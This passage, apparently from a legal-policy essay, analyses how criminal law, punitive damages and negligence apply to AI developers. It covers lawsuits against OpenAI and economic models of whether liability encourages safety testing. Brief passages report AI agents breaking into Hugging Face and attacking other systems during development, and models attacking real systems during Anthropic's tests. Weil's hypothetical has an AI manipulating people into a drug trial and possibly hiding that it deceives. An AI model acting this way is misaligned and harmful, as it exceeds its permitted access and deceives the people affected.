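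Court supervision is less dependable than Slabe suggests. PG&E was on federal probation for the San Bruno crimes when its equipment started the Camp Fire. As that probation ended in January 2022, the judge who had overseen it called the company a "continuing menace to California". Utilities are difficult to punish through probation because a court cannot simply shut off the electricity. A court could take an AI model off the market, at least if the developer had kept the weights on its own servers, and the threat of losing its main product would worry a developer far more than a fine of PG&E's size.

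## Civil lawsuits and punitive damages

PG&E's criminal fine for the Camp Fire deaths was about $3.5 million, but the company agreed to pay $13.5 billion to settle civil claims from that fire and several others. The victims did not have to prove that the company was reckless. People who sue an AI developer can likewise win compensation by showing negligence, which is easier to prove than recklessness, but they have several reasons to try to prove both.

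### What recklessness adds to a negligence claim

Recklessness matters in civil lawsuits mainly because it can lead to punitive damages. Under section 908 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a court may award them for outrageous conduct, including "reckless indifference to the rights of others", but not for ordinary carelessness.

California, where many of the people suing OpenAI have filed, has a demanding version of this rule. Under section 3294 of its Civil Code, the plaintiff must prove oppression, fraud or malice by clear and convincing evidence, a standard between the usual civil one and proof beyond reasonable doubt. Malice includes "despicable conduct" by someone who willfully and consciously disregards other people's safety, even without wanting to hurt anyone. The plaintiff therefore has to prove what the defendant was aware of, much as a prosecutor would. Company D, where nobody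 thought of biological weapons, would probably not have to pay punitive damages in California even if it lost a negligence case.

A company also owes punitive damages only if an officer, director or "managing agent" committed the malicious act, approved it, or knowingly kept an unfit employee in a position to do harm. In *White v. Ultramar* (1999), the California Supreme Court defined managing agents as employees with substantial discretion over decisions that ultimately determine corporate policy, and found that a manager in charge of eight convenience stores qualified. A manager at Company A with the authority to cancel a frontier model's main safety evaluation probably would too, and Company B's executives certainly would. But if a junior engineer at Company B had hidden the alarming result from everyone else, the company would probably owe only compensation. In this respect, California's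 rule protects companies more than federal criminal law does, under which a junior employee's crime can make the company guilty.

Proof of recklessness can also increase ordinary compensation. Ramakrishnan expects juries to award more for pain and suffering when they think the defendant behaved badly, even though these damages are supposed to depend only on how much the victim suffered. California jurors can also increase what a defendant owes indirectly. When several parties cause an injury, each pays only its own share of the damages for suffering, and the jury sets the shares by comparing their fault. Suppose jurors value a victim's suffering at $10 million and assign 80% of the blame to the poisoner and 20% to Company B. The company owes $2 million. If the jurors raise its share to 40% because of its executives' emails, it owes $4 million.

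Liability insurance normally covers negligence. California forbids insurers to cover willful acts, but its courts generally don't treat recklessness alone as willful. Company B's insurer might therefore still have to compensate the victims, unless the policy excluded harm from AI, as some policies now do. California and Florida do not let companies insure themselves against punitive damages for their own misconduct, although many other states do. A developer ordered to pay punitive damages in California would have to pay them itself.

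### The Pinto verdict and the limits on punitive awards

Ford won the criminal case over the Pinto in Indiana, but it had already lost a civil case in California. In May 1972, a nearly new Pinto stalled on a freeway, and another car hit it from behind. The driver, Lilly Gray, died, and her passenger, thirteen-year-old Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe burns. In 1978, a jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge reduced the punitive award to $3.5 million, and an appeals court upheld that amount in *Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981).

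The jury in *Grimshaw* saw evidence from Ford's tests that a prototype's fuel tank had moved forward, punctured and leaked in a rear impact at 21 miles per hour. Changes costing $15.30 per car would have protected the tank at 34 to 38 miles per hour. Senior managers who knew the test results approved production without the changes. The appeals court treated their decision as a conscious disregard of the danger to Ford's customers, and found the managers senior enough for the company to owe punitive damages.

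*Grimshaw* is a close precedent for Company B, whose executives also read an alarming result and left out a precaution. The precedent is limited because a poisoner used Company B's model to commit a crime, which nobody did with the Pinto. California also made punitive damages harder to win in 1987 by requiring clear and convincing evidence.

The U.S. Supreme Court has since limited the size of punitive awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), an insurer refused to settle claims against one of its policyholders for the $50,000 his policy covered, lost at trial, and at first refused to pay the part of the judgment above that limit. Utah's highest court approved $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation. The Supreme Court held that this violated the Constitution's guarantee of due process. It wrote that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation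 will be constitutional, and that where compensation is already substantial, an equal amount may be the most the Constitution allows. Judges must also consider how reprehensible the conduct was and what civil penalties the law sets for similar misconduct.

| Award | Compensation | Punitive damages | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Grimshaw*, jury | $2.5 million | $125 million | 50 to 1 |
| *Grimshaw*, after reduction | $2.5 million | $3.5 million | 1.4 to 1 |
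| *State Farm*, Utah's first decision | $1 million | $145 million | 145 to 1 |
| *State Farm*, after the Supreme Court's decision | $1 million | $9 million | 9 to 1 |

Physical injury and indifference to safety both justify a higher ratio, so Company B's victims would have a better argument for one than State Farm's policyholder had. Suppose they win $20 million in compensation. A court might allow $20 million in punitive damages, or at most about $180 million. OpenAI, which Florida's lawyers valued at more than $850 billion, could easily pay either amount. But under *State Farm*, a defendant's wealth cannot justify an award that would otherwise be unconstitutional. Jurors also may not use one victim's case to punish a company for injuring other people, although they may consider those injuries when judging how reprehensible its conduct was. A large developer therefore faces a greater risk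 from many lawsuits than from one very large verdict.

### *Raine v. OpenAI* and the testing of GPT-4o

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old from California who had killed himself that April, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco. They blame his death on his conversations with ChatGPT, which was then running GPT-4o. According to Ramakrishnan's summary, they also allege that Altman moved GPT-4o's launch to May 13, 2024, to beat Google's new model by a day, that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week, and that Altman "personally overruled" staff who wanted more time for red-teaming.

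Altman's alleged role matters because he is an officer of the company. If the parents could prove he understood the danger and refused the extra time anyway, they would satisfy the managing agent rule and have strong evidence of conscious disregard. If they could prove only that the tests were short, they would have evidence of negligence but would still need to show that somebody senior knew the schedule was unsafe.

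OpenAI answered in November 2025 that it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly before release, including with "state-of-the-art testing regarding user mental health", and that the model had passed. It cited a published safety scorecard and said that Adam had a history of mental illness.

These accounts are partly compatible. A company can run good tests in a week, and a model that passes them can still fail in situations they did not cover. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, so jurors would want to know whether the launch tests included any such conversations. The most useful evidence would be the original test plan, the requests for more time, and Altman's replies.

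Later plaintiffs have made similar allegations. One is the executor of the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself in August 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. The executor also alleges that Microsoft approved the release through a joint safety board "with full knowledge that safety testing had been truncated". The number of lawsuits with similar allegations is weak evidence that they are true, because lawyers can repeat one another's claims without evidence of their own.

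So far, judges have mostly ruled on procedure. On January 30, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy ordered the coordination of 13 cases, including those over the deaths of Raine and Adams, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). One San Francisco court now handles their shared evidence and legal questions. Families have continued to join. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes a suit by the father of Mathias Habib, a fifteen-year-old from Lebanon, and The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) put the number of coordinated cases at 33 in December.

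Soelberg's estate is suing OpenAI separately. The company failed to stop that case, according to the headline of The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. None of these rulings establishes that OpenAI cut its tests short or that doing so was reckless.

### Florida's lawsuit

On June 1, 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and its CEO, Sam Altman. Florida Attorney General Uthmeier called the suit the "first-in-the-nation" case of its kind by a state, according to AP's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman, claiming company concealed serious risks*. The civil suit is separate from his criminal investigation.

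The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) repeats the allegation about GPT-4o's one-week evaluation and adds quotations from insiders. OpenAI's preparedness team, which tests for catastrophic risks, reportedly admitted the process was "squeezed" and "not the best way to do it". An employee said colleagues had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. The complaint also describes a December 2022 board meeting at which Altman allegedly assured directors that a safety panel had approved many features of GPT-4, some of which it had not approved.

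If true, the story about the board would help show that Altman was willing to bypass safety reviews, but it concerns a different model and would not prove what he knew about GPT-4o. Florida's lawyers took much of this material from news articles. Except for the defendants' public statements, they make their allegations "upon information and belief", meaning they believe the allegations but do not claim to know them first-hand.

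The state's ten claims require different levels of fault. For gross negligence, it alleges "conscious disregard or indifference" to people's lives and safety, closely following Florida's statute on punitive damages. That statute bars plaintiffs from claiming punitive damages until they have shown the judge evidence that could support them. This rule may explain why the state reserved the right to seek punitive damages on this claim, although it also listed them among the remedies it requested. Florida usually limits punitive damages to three times compensation or $500,000, whichever is greater. The limit rises to four times compensation or $2 million if the people making policy actually knew how dangerous their conduct was and acted solely for unreasonable financial gain. There is no limit if the defendant specifically intended harm and caused it.

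The state's consumer protection claims require a much lower level of fault. A company that willfully uses unfair or deceptive practices owes up to $10,000 per violation, and under this statute "willfully" includes cases where the company should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. This standard, called constructive knowledge, is well below recklessness. Florida says ChatGPT has millions of users in the state. If a court treated misleading one million of them as one million violations, the maximum penalty would be $10 billion, although a judge might count the violations very differently.

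One of these claims is that OpenAI falsely represented that ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing. To win on this claim, the state would have to show that the representation was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, but not that a longer test would have saved anyone's life.

Over the summer, the parties disputed which court should hear the case. Breckenridge (2026) reported in *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* that the case was before Cannon in July and that the state wanted it back in Highlands County. A federal judge returned it to state court in September, according to Dickerson (2026) in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*. The ruling did not decide whether the claims were true.

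On September 28, Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. He also asked it to keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT and to stop the company from misrepresenting the chatbot's safety. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the motion cites OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face, an attack on the coding service RubyGems and attempted hacks of US government websites. Florida's lawyers argue that OpenAI's leaders have publicly supported such limits and "have asked the government to tie them to the mast".

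This argument is weaker than it sounds, because an executive can want rules that bind every developer without agreeing to an order that stops only one company while its rivals continue. The agents' attacks are better evidence, because they suggest that OpenAI has had trouble controlling its models during development as well as after release. But the lawsuit mainly concerns harm to people who use ChatGPT, so the judge may doubt that stopping research on new models is a suitable remedy. OpenAI could also object that a Florida judge would be regulating work done in California. The request was pending at the end of September.

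### The shooting victims' lawsuits

Survivors of the Florida State University shooting and relatives of people killed in it have sued OpenAI in federal court in Tallahassee. Vandana Joshi, who represents the estate of Tiru Chabba, names OpenAI and the accused gunman in her *Complaint*. Elizabeth Mall names OpenAI and Altman in her *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial*, as does Madison Askins in a separate suit.

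OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss at least one of the victims' suits. The company denies that it could have known of the gunman's plan and says it had no duty to warn anyone, Law360 reported. It has also invoked the First Amendment. In October, a victim's widow told the court that the amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

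A 2025 decision by another federal judge in Florida may help the victims. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a chatbot after her son's suicide. The judge allowed most of the case to proceed, treating the chatbot as a product and declining at that stage to treat its output as protected speech. The decision does not bind the Tallahassee court, but if that court agreed with it, the victims could argue that ChatGPT's design was defective without proving that anyone at OpenAI knew about the gunman. To win punitive damages, they would still need evidence of what the company's managers knew.

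### Would the missing test have prevented the injury?

A plaintiff who proves that a developer carelessly skipped a test must also prove that skipping it, and not just the model, caused her injury. Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar who favors strict liability for AI developers, argues that this requirement will make it hard to hold them liable for negligence. As Ramakrishnan explains the argument, someone hurt by a chatbot's dangerous advice would have to show that further testing would have led the developer to withhold the model or add a safeguard. It may be difficult to show what the test would have found, because nobody can trace the advice through the model's inner workings.

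Suppose there is a 90% chance that Company A's canceled evaluation would have revealed the model's capability, a 70% chance that the managers would then have added safeguards, an 80% chance that those safeguards would have stopped this poisoner, and an 80% chance that he would not have found equally good help elsewhere. If each figure assumes that the earlier steps happened, the chance that the evaluation would have prevented the poisoning is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 40%. Each step is likely, but the victim would lose because she must show that the whole sequence is more likely than not.

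The managers should not benefit from the possibility that they would have ignored the result. The House of Lords dealt with a similar problem in *Bolitho* (1997). A hospital doctor had failed to attend a sick child and said that she would not have given him the necessary treatment even if she had come. The Lords accepted that a defendant cannot escape liability by claiming that she would have been negligent again. If any careful developer would have added safeguards after the evaluation, a court following this reasoning would treat that step as certain. The victim's chance would rise to about 58%, and she would win.

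AI also makes it unusually easy to investigate what the canceled evaluation would have found. If Company A still has the model, the victim's experts can run the evaluation themselves. They would have to use methods available at the time of release, because newer ones might reveal a capability that nobody could have found then. They would also need the version that was released, since developers often change a model after launch.

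Ramakrishnan replies to Weil that courts often relax the proof of causation when the defendant's fault is clear. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and his young son drowned in a motel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the warning sign the law required. Nobody saw how it happened. The California Supreme Court made the motel's owners prove that the missing lifeguard had not caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard would also have been a witness. The same reasoning applies to a developer that cancels an evaluation, because the cancellation leaves the victim without the best evidence of what the evaluation would have shown.

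In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a woman developed a fatal lung disease after government doctors prescribed twice the maximum recommended dose of a drug. Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it increases the chance of a certain kind of accident, and such an accident happens, a judge or jury may conclude that the negligence caused it. Ramakrishnan adds that jurors usually decide carelessness and causation in a single verdict, so strong evidence of fault can make up for weaker evidence of causation. This gives plaintiffs another reason to prove recklessness even when negligence would be enough.

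These decisions weaken Weil's objection but do not remove it. A lifeguard can pull a swimmer out of a pool, but a test prevents an injury only if somebody acts on the result. Under Calabresi's reasoning, the injury must also be the kind whose risk made the conduct careless. Company A's victims meet this condition because the canceled evaluation was supposed to detect whether the model could help with biological weapons. Company D's victims could make the same argument about the test the company never ran, but would have more trouble proving recklessness.

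The condition is harder to satisfy in *Raine*. According to Florida's complaint, the team that felt "squeezed" tests for catastrophic risks. More weeks of testing whether GPT-4o could help make a weapon might have revealed nothing about how it would respond to a suicidal teenager over several months. Adam Raine's parents would need evidence that the original schedule included tests for that behavior, or that a careful developer would have added them.

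Florida's lawyers cite OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI was describing an update from late April 2025, about two weeks after Adam died, so a longer evaluation in May 2024 could not have detected the fault. The admission would be more useful to a plaintiff who was harmed after the update and could show that OpenAI had failed to test it properly.

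Weil objects more broadly that negligence law cannot deal with dangerous behavior that no known precaution would have predicted or prevented. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing the model despite that danger can itself be negligent. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), for example, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows or should know is too harmful for anyone to use. In Ramakrishnan's view, a developer that defended itself by saying it had no way to reduce a serious danger would risk punitive damages.

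A plaintiff who challenges the release itself does not have to prove what a test the developer did not run would have found, but she does have to persuade a jury that the developer should not have released the model. This is hard to argue about a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people use safely.

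## Whether liability encourages or discourages testing

Victims who want punitive damages need evidence of what a developer's managers knew, and the best evidence is often the result of a test the developer ran itself. If Company B had never run its evaluation, the victims' lawyers would have no alarming result to show a jury. A developer that thinks only about lawsuits may therefore prefer not to test.

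Testing can also help a developer in court, because it is evidence of care. Ramakrishnan accepts this but warns that a record of investigated risks gives plaintiffs' lawyers more "attack surface". Such a record can help them prove that the model caused the injury and that the company was aware of the danger. Which effect is stronger depends largely on how courts treat companies that don't test.

### What economic theory predicts

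The economist Steven Shavell found in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992) that strict liability gives companies the right incentive to learn about the risks they create, according to Bajtelsmit and Thistle's *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (2014). A company that must pay for all the harm it causes also pays for harm that results from its own ignorance. It will therefore run a $2 million test that would let it cheaply prevent $5 million of expected harm. If the test would prevent only $1 million of expected harm, the company won't run it, and society is also better off without it.

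Shavell found that under negligence, the incentive to test depends on the details of the rule. For example, if a court judges a company's precautions only by what the company knew, the company can lower the standard it must meet by learning less. That advantage disappears if the court also asks whether the company should have tested. Shavell and Louis Kaplow argued that negligence can even make companies gather too much information, because a company that learns what level of care is required and then meets it is not liable.

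These results hold only if victims can prove their cases and companies can pay. As Shavell pointed out in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, liability gives a weaker incentive when companies might escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay in full. Both problems affect AI. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses an AI system to help steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which company's.

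Insurance can further weaken the incentive to test. In Bajtelsmit and Thistle's model, a company that has not investigated its product can insure it at a price based on the average risk across safe and dangerous products. A company that investigates may discover that its product is dangerous and face higher costs. A company that dislikes risk may therefore prefer not to test, even when the test is free. This probably matters more for a small developer than for one worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

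### Toxic chemicals and the reward for ignorance

In *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, the legal scholar Wendy Wagner (1997) argued that American courts had given chemical manufacturers a strong reason not to test. She reported that no toxicity research was available for more than 80% of the chemicals in commerce. Someone who blames a chemical for her cancer must produce scientific research showing that it can cause such an illness. Few victims can pay for that research, and a government study of a single chemical took six to eight years. If the manufacturer has done no research either, the victim usually has no case, a result Wagner calls "immunity for ignorance".

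She also describes a "penalty for knowledge", in which a manufacturer that studies its product may produce the evidence that victims lack. Courts do not reliably protect manufacturers that test. Some states excuse a manufacturer whose testing was as good as science allowed, but others do not, and plaintiffs can often choose where to sue. Even where this defense exists, a jury may decide that the testing fell slightly short.

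Wagner separates questions that science cannot answer from questions that nobody has paid to answer. Researchers might need six million rodents to show that a chemical gives cancer to fewer than one animal in a million, but basic toxicity tests are quite feasible. Wagner objects that courts make victims bear both kinds of uncertainty, and argues that manufacturers should be responsible for basic testing. The same distinction applies to AI. Nobody can ethically ask volunteers to make a real pathogen with a model's help, but a developer can measure how well volunteers do on harmless substitute tasks.

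Wagner also criticizes Shavell's conclusion about strict liability, which she thinks wrongly assumes that victims have other sources of information. When the manufacturer's research is the only way to link a product to a disease, a manufacturer that must pay for every proven injury can still save money by not doing the research.

Margaret Berger, a law professor writing about toxic products in 1997, explained why a corporation might rationally decide not to test and disclose. She proposed that victims should no longer have to prove that a substance can cause their type of illness. Companies would instead be liable for failing to develop and share important information about risks. *Cancel Causation*, a post on the lawyer Nathan Schachtman's blog, attacks the proposal for replacing causation with "normative feelings". The proposal does have a serious drawback, because companies could have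 to pay for illnesses their products did not cause. If a court extended it to AI, Company A might have to compensate the victims of a poisoner who had consulted its model and learned nothing useful.

Wagner (2004) found that companies that assess their own harms can attract more regulation, and that companies with a lot at stake also spend money discrediting public research. *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (Wagner 2022) proposes that liability rules require corporations to investigate harms they have deliberately avoided learning about. It builds on Alexandra Lahav's "knowledge remedy", under which a court can order a defendant to pay for research.

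AI developers have less to gain from ignorance than chemical manufacturers do, at least when they keep their models on their own servers. Wagner's argument is mainly about diseases that appear decades after exposure. When an attacker uses a chatbot, the developer may have a log of the conversation, and the victims' experts can test the saved model. Frontier developers also publish many test results voluntarily, which suggests that fear of lawsuits doesn't determine everything they do. Wagner's argument applies better to models that people download and run privately, and to psychological harm that develops slowly and has several possible causes.

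In one respect, though, AI developers have less reason to test than the makers of other dangerous products. Ramakrishnan points out that regulators often push those makers to test and disclose, while AI developers have faced little comparable pressure.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that has a 10% chance of being dangerous. If it is dangerous, there is a 20% chance that someone will use it to cause $1 billion of harm. The expected harm is 10% × 20% × $1 billion, or $20 million.

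If the developer releases the model without testing it and the harm occurs, the victims have a 50% chance of proving their case, which makes the developer's expected cost $10 million. A test would cost $2 million, and fixing a dangerous model would cost $150 million, including the sales lost to delay. Because there is only a 10% chance that the model needs fixing, the expected cost of testing it and fixing it if necessary is $17 million ($2 million plus 10% of $150 million).

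The developer could also test the model and release it even if the result is bad. A bad result would raise the victims' chance of winning to 90%, and the jury would add punitive damages that bring the total to four times the harm. The expected liability is 10% × 20% × 90% × $4 billion, or $72 million, on top of the cost of the test.

| Choice | Expected cost to the developer | Expected cost to society |
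|---|---|---|
| Release without testing | $10 million | $20 million |
| Test, and fix the model if it is dangerous | $17 million | $17 million |
| Test, and release the model even if it is dangerous | $74 million | $22 million |

The developer saves $7 million by not testing, although testing and fixing would leave society $3 million better off.

The developer avoids the test because a bad result would force it to spend $150 million on a fix. Punitive damages do not directly deter it from testing, since a developer that tested would fix the model and never pay them. But weakening the penalty for a knowing release would not solve the problem. If victims of a knowing release also won only half the time and recovered only their losses, the developer could release a model it knew to be dangerous at an expected cost of 20% × 50% × $1 billion, or $100 million. That is less than the cost of the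 fix, so the developer would release the model whatever the test showed.

Courts could instead raise the cost of not testing. Let w be the probability that a court would treat a developer that avoided the test as though it had known the result. The expected cost of not testing, in millions of dollars, is then:

10 × (1 − w) + 72 × w = 10 + 62w

This exceeds the $17 million cost of testing and fixing when w is above 7/62, or about 11%. Punishing one in eight developers that avoid tests would therefore be enough, if developers expected it.

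The threshold is much higher for a developer that cannot pay the full damages. Suppose its assets are worth $1.5 billion. It can pay ordinary compensation of $1 billion, but not $4 billion. Its expected liability for a knowing release falls from $72 million to 10% × 20% × 90% × $1.5 billion, or $27 million. The cost of not testing becomes 10 + 17w, and testing saves money only if w is greater than 7/17, or about 41%.

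### When the fix is incomplete

The calculation assumes that the test is always right, that the fix removes all the danger, and that managers care only about expected costs, not their consciences or the company's reputation.

Suppose the fix removes only 90% of the danger. Testing and fixing would still be worthwhile for society, because they would cost $17 million and leave $2 million of expected harm, for a total of $19 million. Whether the developer tests would then depend on what courts would do if the remaining danger caused an injury.

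| Treatment of a developer that tested, fixed the model and still caused harm | Expected cost of testing and fixing | w needed to make testing pay |
|---|---|---|
| It owes nothing | $17 million | 11% |
| Victims win half the time and recover their losses | $18 million | 13% |
| Courts treat it as having knowingly released a dangerous model | $24.2 million | 23% |

If courts punish an incomplete fix as severely as no fix at all, it takes twice as much pressure to make developers test. A company then faces Wagner's penalty for knowledge even though it acted on what it learned. Courts can largely avoid this by following *Farmer*, which protects those who respond reasonably to a known risk.

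### Cases that willful blindness misses

The developer in the example might not be willfully blind, because it believes there is only a 10% chance that its model is dangerous, and *Global-Tech* requires belief in a high probability. Victims could argue instead that it was reckless, since a 2% chance of a billion-dollar disaster may well be a substantial risk. A developer that is nearly certain its model is dangerous should add safeguards whether or not it tests, so tests are useful mainly to developers that are unsure. Those developers are also the hardest to call willfully blind.

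The doctrine is even harder to apply to Company D because nobody there suspected anything. For such a company, w is close to zero, so the doctrine gives it no reason to start testing and may even give a cynical company a reason to avoid hiring biologists who would raise the subject. Negligence still applies, but with the figures above, victims would have to win 85% of the time, rather than half, before testing cost less than not testing. Evidence that other developers routinely run the test would improve victims' chances, though perhaps not by enough.

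A developer can also save money by using a vague or weak test. Suppose the $2 million test detects only 70% of dangerous models, and victims of the other 30% win half the time. The developer's expected cost is $2 million for the test, $10.5 million for fixes and $3 million for liability, or $15.5 million in total, compared with $17 million for a perfect test. With a test that never detects anything, the total falls to $12 million, so the developer will spend the least by choosing such a test if judges accept any test as a genuine attempt to find out whether a model is dangerous.

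Judges can recognize the crudest uses of weak testing to avoid knowledge. The Supreme Court was not persuaded by Pentalpha's legal opinion, because the company had hidden its copying from the lawyer. But an AI developer has many innocent reasons for choosing a short or simple test, and an ambiguous result lets managers say honestly that they did not think the danger highly probable. To prevent weak testing, a court would have to judge the quality of the test, which is a question of negligence.

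Companies can also avoid written warnings. Suppose w is 30% when a scientist emails her concerns to a manager and 5% when she mentions them over lunch. The expected cost of not testing is $28.6 million after the email but only $13.1 million after the lunch, so the company tests only if she sends the email. Companies generally must preserve relevant documents once they expect a lawsuit, but they have no general duty to put every concern in writing. The conversation is still risky for the managers, because the scientist may testify about it.

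### Strict liability and its limits

If the developer in the example were strictly liable and victims always recovered their losses, releasing the model without testing would cost it $20 million, while testing and fixing the model would cost $17 million. The developer would therefore test, and courts would not have to decide what its managers believed.

Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) calls on legislatures to adopt this rule for catastrophic harm from frontier AI. Its model bill rests partly on the argument that the public cannot trust the most powerful AI companies to take reasonable care. *Untangling AI Liability* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026) proposes strict liability for some AI harms and negligence or product liability for others.

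Ramakrishnan doubts that strict liability would solve the testing problem. Evidence of bad conduct would still expose a company to punitive damages and larger awards for pain and suffering. Legislatures could abolish both, but he thinks this would have a serious drawback, since compensation alone can leave companies too little reason to be careful. Victims would also still have to prove that the model caused their injuries. In the example, strict liability makes testing worthwhile for the company only if victims can prove this more than 85% of the time.

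A developer can make that proof harder by publishing the weights. If an attacker uses a model on the developer's servers, it may be possible to identify the model from the logs. If he downloads the model and runs it on his own computer, the victims may never find out which model he used. Open release makes misuse harder to prevent, yet it can reduce what the developer expects to pay. Ramakrishnan argues that this incentive is worse under strict liability, because under negligence a jury might find the decision to publish careless.

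Suppose victims can trace an attack to the model 90% of the time if the developer hosts the model and 30% of the time if it publishes the weights. Suppose also that, under a negligence standard, a jury would find the developer careless in 50% of traced cases if it hosted the model and 80% if it published the weights.

| Rule | Chance of paying for an attack if the model is hosted | Chance of paying if the weights are published |
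|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 90% | 30% |
| Negligence | 45% | 24% |

Publishing the weights cuts the developer's expected liability by two-thirds under strict liability and by a little under half under negligence. These figures support Ramakrishnan's comparison but also show its limits. Even if every jury found publication careless, the developer would pay in only 30% of cases, because the rest could not be traced.

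### Harm too large to pay for

Ramakrishnan's other main objection to strict liability concerns insolvency. In one of his examples, a developer with $5 billion in assets risks causing $200 billion of harm and can choose a basic, an advanced or a comprehensive safety program. Because it cannot lose more than $5 billion, it ignores most of the benefit of a better program.

| Safety program | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Developer's total expected cost under strict liability | Society's total expected cost |
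|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic program, although the comprehensive one is far better for society. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives the developer a strong incentive to do more, because a careful company may owe nothing. If juries would always excuse a developer with the advanced program, that program would cost a total of $50 million, compared with $60 million for the basic one. The company's lawyers could then tell its executives that better testing might save the business from bankruptcy, an argument they would not have under strict liability.

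Ramakrishnan thinks negligence would also encourage the developer to adopt the comprehensive program, but his own figures suggest it would not. A jury that weighed costs against benefits should demand that program, since the additional $150 million prevents $800 million of expected harm. But the program would cost the developer $200 million, while keeping the basic program and risking bankruptcy would cost it a total of $60 million. Negligence therefore encourages precautions that are cheap relative to the company's assets, which include most tests, but not very expensive ones.

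Ramakrishnan acknowledges that insolvency remains a severe problem under negligence. He adds that liability could make a developer more reckless after a disaster. A company that expects to go bankrupt when the victims win in court has little left to lose, so it might rush out a more powerful model to try to earn enough to survive. He therefore concludes that developers need legal duties to investigate risks before anyone is hurt, with independent parties checking that they do.

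### Weil's punitive damages for near misses

Weil draws a different conclusion from the same problem. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) rejects the view that tort law should mainly fill gaps until regulation arrives. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* combines strict liability with an unusual form of punitive damages. When an AI system causes a modest injury in a way that could easily have become a catastrophe, the company would pay for the injury and for the uninsurable risk it had taken.

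Weil gives the example of a company that asks an AI system to run a drug trial. The system cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it manipulates some into joining, and some suffer terrible side effects. The company can compensate those people. But the system has shown that it will deceive people to achieve a goal, and a more capable one might have hidden this until it could do far more damage. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil writes that punitive damages would "pull forward" liability that courts could never collect after a catastrophe. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, he explains that the amount companies expect to pay should roughly equal the harm they expect to cause.

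Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $100 million, but a company that can pay at most $10 billion expects to lose only $1 million. If near misses are 100 times as likely as the catastrophe, a court could charge the company about $10 billion for each one, which would raise its expected loss to the full $100 million before any catastrophe occurs. If near misses are only ten times as likely, the charge would have to be about $100 billion, which the company could not pay. More generally, Weil states that punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, but only ten times that loss if there are ten.

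According to Harvard College (2026), Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, in amounts that rise with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. Insurers would then have their own reason to ask for test results before setting a price. Insurance would raise the limit on how much victims can recover but not remove it, because insurers' assets are limited too.

These damages would be hard to award under existing law. Courts award punitive damages for recklessness or worse, while Weil would impose them on companies that had followed best practices. Awarding $10 billion in punitive damages on top of $10 million in compensation would also be a ratio of 1,000 to 1, and *State Farm* allows few awards above a single-digit ratio. A legislature could create a separate civil penalty, but judges would still have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that had never happened.

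The proposal would weaken one reason for staying ignorant, because a company would owe the extra damages whether or not it had known of the danger. But it could give companies a new reason to hide or suppress near misses. Weil concedes that developers might work hard to eliminate the small incidents that lead to lawsuits without doing much about the catastrophic risk behind them. He would therefore have companies owe much more where preventing the small incident would also have reduced the catastrophic risk.

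Concealment is harder to deal with. In 2026, Anthropic searched its own records and disclosed that its models had attacked real systems during tests. Under Weil's rule, a developer that found a similar incident might owe far more than the cost of repairing the damage, so developers would have a strong reason not to search. Judges would also depend on the developer's tests to estimate the size of the risk. If they estimated a lower risk when tests were missing, developers would again profit from ignorance. Judges could prevent this by assuming a high risk wherever a developer had skipped a reasonable test.

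## Experiments on jurors and on people who avoid information

Liability can encourage testing only if jurors apply the levels of fault roughly as the law intends. Researchers have checked whether ordinary people do this, mostly by giving them short fictional stories about someone who causes harm. Other experiments examine how often people choose ignorance and how that changes their behavior.

### Telling knowledge from recklessness

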